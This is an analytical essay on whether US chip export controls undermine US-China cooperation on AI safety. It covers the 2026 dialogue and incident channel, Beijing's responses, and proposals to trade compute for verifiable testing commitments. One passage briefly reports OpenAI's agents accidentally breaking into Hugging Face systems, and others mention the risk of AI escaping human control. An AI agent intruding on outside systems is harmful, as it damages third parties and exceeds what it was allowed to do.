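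Zilan Qian has argued that calling export controls "AI safety" damages the cause of safety in China. According to *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to her essay, she describes American researchers who assumed Chinese colleagues would support their work on the controls. The reply agrees that this assumption was foolish, since the controls create winners and losers, and concedes that containment hampers engagement a little. But it argues that both can continue, partly because different organisations carry them out. The US government restricts chips, while groups such as METR and Concordia AI talk to Chinese developers.

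The Future of Life Institute judged that Chinese companies' safety grades largely reflect regulation, so chip controls would do the most harm to safety if they led Beijing to delay binding rules on frontier risks. But Beijing has its own reasons to want such rules, since an AI that escapes control would threaten the Communist Party regardless of US chip policy.

With the AI Safety Index grades as safety scores, doubling the American compute advantage raised overall safety, S, by 0.069 and left Chinese developers with a thirteenth of the frontier. To cancel that gain, their average score would have to fall by 13 × 0.069, or about 0.9. Their average is only 0.74, so they could not cancel the gain even if they stopped all safety work, though S can miss the danger of a single careless release. A far smaller fall in the American average would cancel it. Lost cooperation might therefore do more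 harm by making American developers hurry, if they give up hope that China will slow down with them, than by making Chinese developers less careful.

### What the two governments agreed in September

Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results. On AI, the two governments agreed to:

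- set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November;
- establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The White House text is almost identical, but it calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and promises the next exchange "by" November (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face shows how a US-China incident channel could be useful. Five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack and OpenAI's admission that it was responsible. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have spent those days suspecting an American cyberattack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had warned in May about this kind of misreading, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. An early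 call from Washington could help, but only if OpenAI had already informed US officials and Beijing believed their explanation.

The Chinese list does not mention chips or export controls, and it contains no commitment to test models before release, limit their abilities or let the other country check anything. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By mid-November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

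Experts disagree about whether such a channel would work. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, takes the two countries' military maritime talks as a model and finds that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. An article on the website China-US Focus called an AI hotline "of questionable value" because earlier US-China crisis lines had worked badly. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up.

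The dialogue could do more for safety practices than a hotline, which limits the damage after something has gone wrong but doesn't make a developer test more before a release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Beijing agreed to all this after almost four years of chip controls, and less than three weeks after American agencies had accused six Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation, so the controls had not made cooperation impossible. But the agreement was easy to reach because neither government had to give up anything. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

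### Beijing's response to Amodei

Amodei's first pacing essay appeared on 12 September, less than two weeks before Xi's visit. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. Stan observes that the ministry responded as if the essay had been written by the White House rather than the head of one company.

The state newspaper Global Times then asked three Chinese researchers about the essay. Xiang Ligang called the proposal inappropriate, groundless and hostile. He pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models so that the American lead grows. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure"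 once people describe its technology as decisive for national security and civilisation.

This is the most direct evidence that chip controls can discredit a safety proposal. A plan that slowed only American developers would not have harmed China, so Xiang was presumably objecting to the chip restrictions and the aim of widening the American lead. A Chinese researcher who praised the essay would have risked appearing to support both.

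Beijing apparently kept its hostility toward Amodei separate from its talks with Washington. A week after the ministry's statement, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials had discussed AI alongside their trade consultations, and the incident channel followed within days. Amodei later welcomed the hotline in a footnote to an essay in which he again called for "holding the line on export controls".

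### The November rule and the Shenzhen meeting

The remote-access rule was a harder test of the relationship because it came from the US government and threatened compute that Chinese developers were using. The Commerce Department announced it on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen.

Beijing objected the next day. A foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), said the rule ran counter to the two sides' common understandings. The commerce ministry made a similar complaint and threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The September list contained no promise about chips, so the complaint seems to rest on the list's general language about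 stability and respect.

Trump and Xi still met on the day the rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Xinhua's Russian-language report says Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

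Beijing could have responded to the tighter controls by cancelling the meeting or refusing to discuss AI, but it did neither, which suggests that tighter controls don't always end cooperation. But friendly statements from leaders don't show whether Chinese officials will share test results or report an embarrassing accident. Beijing may also retaliate later. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, which gives Beijing a reason to wait, and data centres already serving Chinese companies have until February to get licences.

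### Why talks stopped and started again

Official contacts since 2022 do not follow chip policy closely.

| Period | Chip policy | Official contacts on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to November 2024 | First controls, then tighter ones | First formal talks in Geneva in May 2024, then an understanding on human control of nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 to April 2026 | Tighter at first, then mostly looser | No formal talks |
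| May to October 2026 | H200 sales allowed under licence | Agreements on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | New limits on remote access | Leaders discuss AI risks in Shenzhen |

The US and China began talking about AI safety while Washington was tightening chip controls, though Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the early results modest. The two governments held no formal talks during 2025, when Washington dropped the diffusion rule and let Nvidia sell the H20 again. If chip policy were the main influence, talks should have been more likely in 2025 than while the controls were tightening.

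*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) gives other reasons why the dialogue stalled and why interest in it returned. It quotes someone who urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and found that they "didn't seem particularly interested". They changed their minds because Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. In September, the Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise cited faster AI progress and recent accidents as reasons for the two countries to discuss the risk of losing control of AI.

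Chinese suspicion of these talks also has several sources. Asia Times (2026) reported in the summer that state media and commentators thought Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage, and that they expected tighter controls whatever happened.

Almost none of this evidence isolates the effect of chip policy. The table covers only a handful of events, and during the same years the two countries fought a trade war and argued over Taiwan, and the US changed presidents. The controls also grew out of a rivalry that would have strained cooperation anyway. Talks might have been deeper if Washington had never restricted chips, but nobody can tell by how much.

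China's AI safety advocates were still speaking publicly after more than three years of chip controls. *China-US launch AI dialogue* reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. A month earlier, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had asked for official talks to resume. The official newspaper People's Daily described AI safety as a shared challenge just before the May summit. It is hard to argue that the controls silenced these advocates, though the advocates might have had more influence without the controls.

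### Chinese developers and foreign testers

Comparing Chinese developers' contacts with foreign evaluators before and after the chip controls would show little, because most of the contacts that the controls might have damaged did not yet exist when the controls began in 2022. The British and American testing institutes date from 2023, and few models anywhere in 2022 were capable enough to need tests for dangerous abilities.

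Some US-China contacts on AI safety began while the chip controls were in force. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* says that engagement with Chinese developers on safety frameworks has had some success. Z.ai lets outside evaluators publish their results uncensored, while DeepSeek doesn't answer the Future of Life Institute's surveys. Both companies face American chip controls, so the controls alone can't explain why Z.ai is more open to outsiders.

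Open weights also let foreign testers work without a developer's help. The British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 within a week of its release. But a test can delay a release only if it happens beforehand, which requires the developer to trust the tester. The American institute, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip rules, so a Chinese company has an obvious reason not to give it an unreleased model. The controls may damage shared testing most by discouraging this early access.

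Unofficial meetings between experts, known as Track II talks, are one way around the problem. Xiao Qian and others discussed them in a Tsinghua University programme that described a setting of "expanding controls". In May, Xiao had called a broad cooperation agreement unrealistic and recommended narrower work, including joint exercises and technical exchanges on safety testing.

### Controls as leverage

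Supporters of the controls can argue that they give Beijing a reason to negotiate. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), Beijing wants to forestall new American tariffs and export controls, so it might make concessions to avoid them. A country that expects to fall further behind also gains more from an agreement on a mutual slowdown than one that expects to overtake its rival. But it could also decide to speed up, and Bauschard's warning about Taiwan describes a worse reaction.

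So far there is little sign that Washington has used this leverage to get safety commitments. The September agreement doesn't link AI safety to chips, and analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from three summits with Xi.

A middle position is to ease the controls in exchange for safety commitments that Washington can verify. In return for more compute, China might require developers to test models for hacking and weapons-related abilities before publishing their weights. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* compares chip controls to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while cooperating on nuclear power. The comparison is incomplete, because countries that renounced nuclear weapons were promised access to civilian nuclear technology, and the chip controls offer China nothing equivalent.

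Rented compute would suit such a trade better than chips, because Washington can withdraw it if China breaks its promises. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* similarly suggests banning chip sales but allowing broad cloud access, with monitoring for dangerous uses. The November rule already lets officials decide licences case by case, so they could attach safety conditions. Based on Rhodium's scenarios, allowing cloud rentals and H200 sales would shorten the Chinese lag in 2027 by about three months. The trade would be worthwhile if the safety commitments reduced the danger by more than the shorter lag increased it.

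China's terms might be hard for Washington to accept. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, also quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, says China would refuse to be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. She wants each side to share incident reports and testing methods, so American developers would probably have to accept obligations too. Verification is even harder, because inspectors can count the chips in a data centre more easily than they can establish whether a company tested its best model honestly or has a better one it hasn't disclosed.

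*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, published by the British think tank Chatham House in April 2026, doubts that chips give Washington lasting leverage. It argues that smuggling weakens the controls, that better algorithms reduce the need for hardware, and that countries also compete on how widely they use AI. It appeared before the remote-access rule and the delays at Chinese developers, which suggest that compute still matters a great deal. Its criticism of Washington's inconsistency is harder to rebut, because Beijing has little reason to make lasting concessions for access that the same president or the next one might take away.

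Washington also has to offer something Beijing wants. Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200, partly because Beijing prefers to build its own industry. Foreign data centres, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines would be worth more to China, but supporters of the controls least want to give these up. If Congress writes more of the controls into law, the president will have less freedom to trade them. US leverage will also shrink as Huawei's output grows, though some should last until at least 2030.
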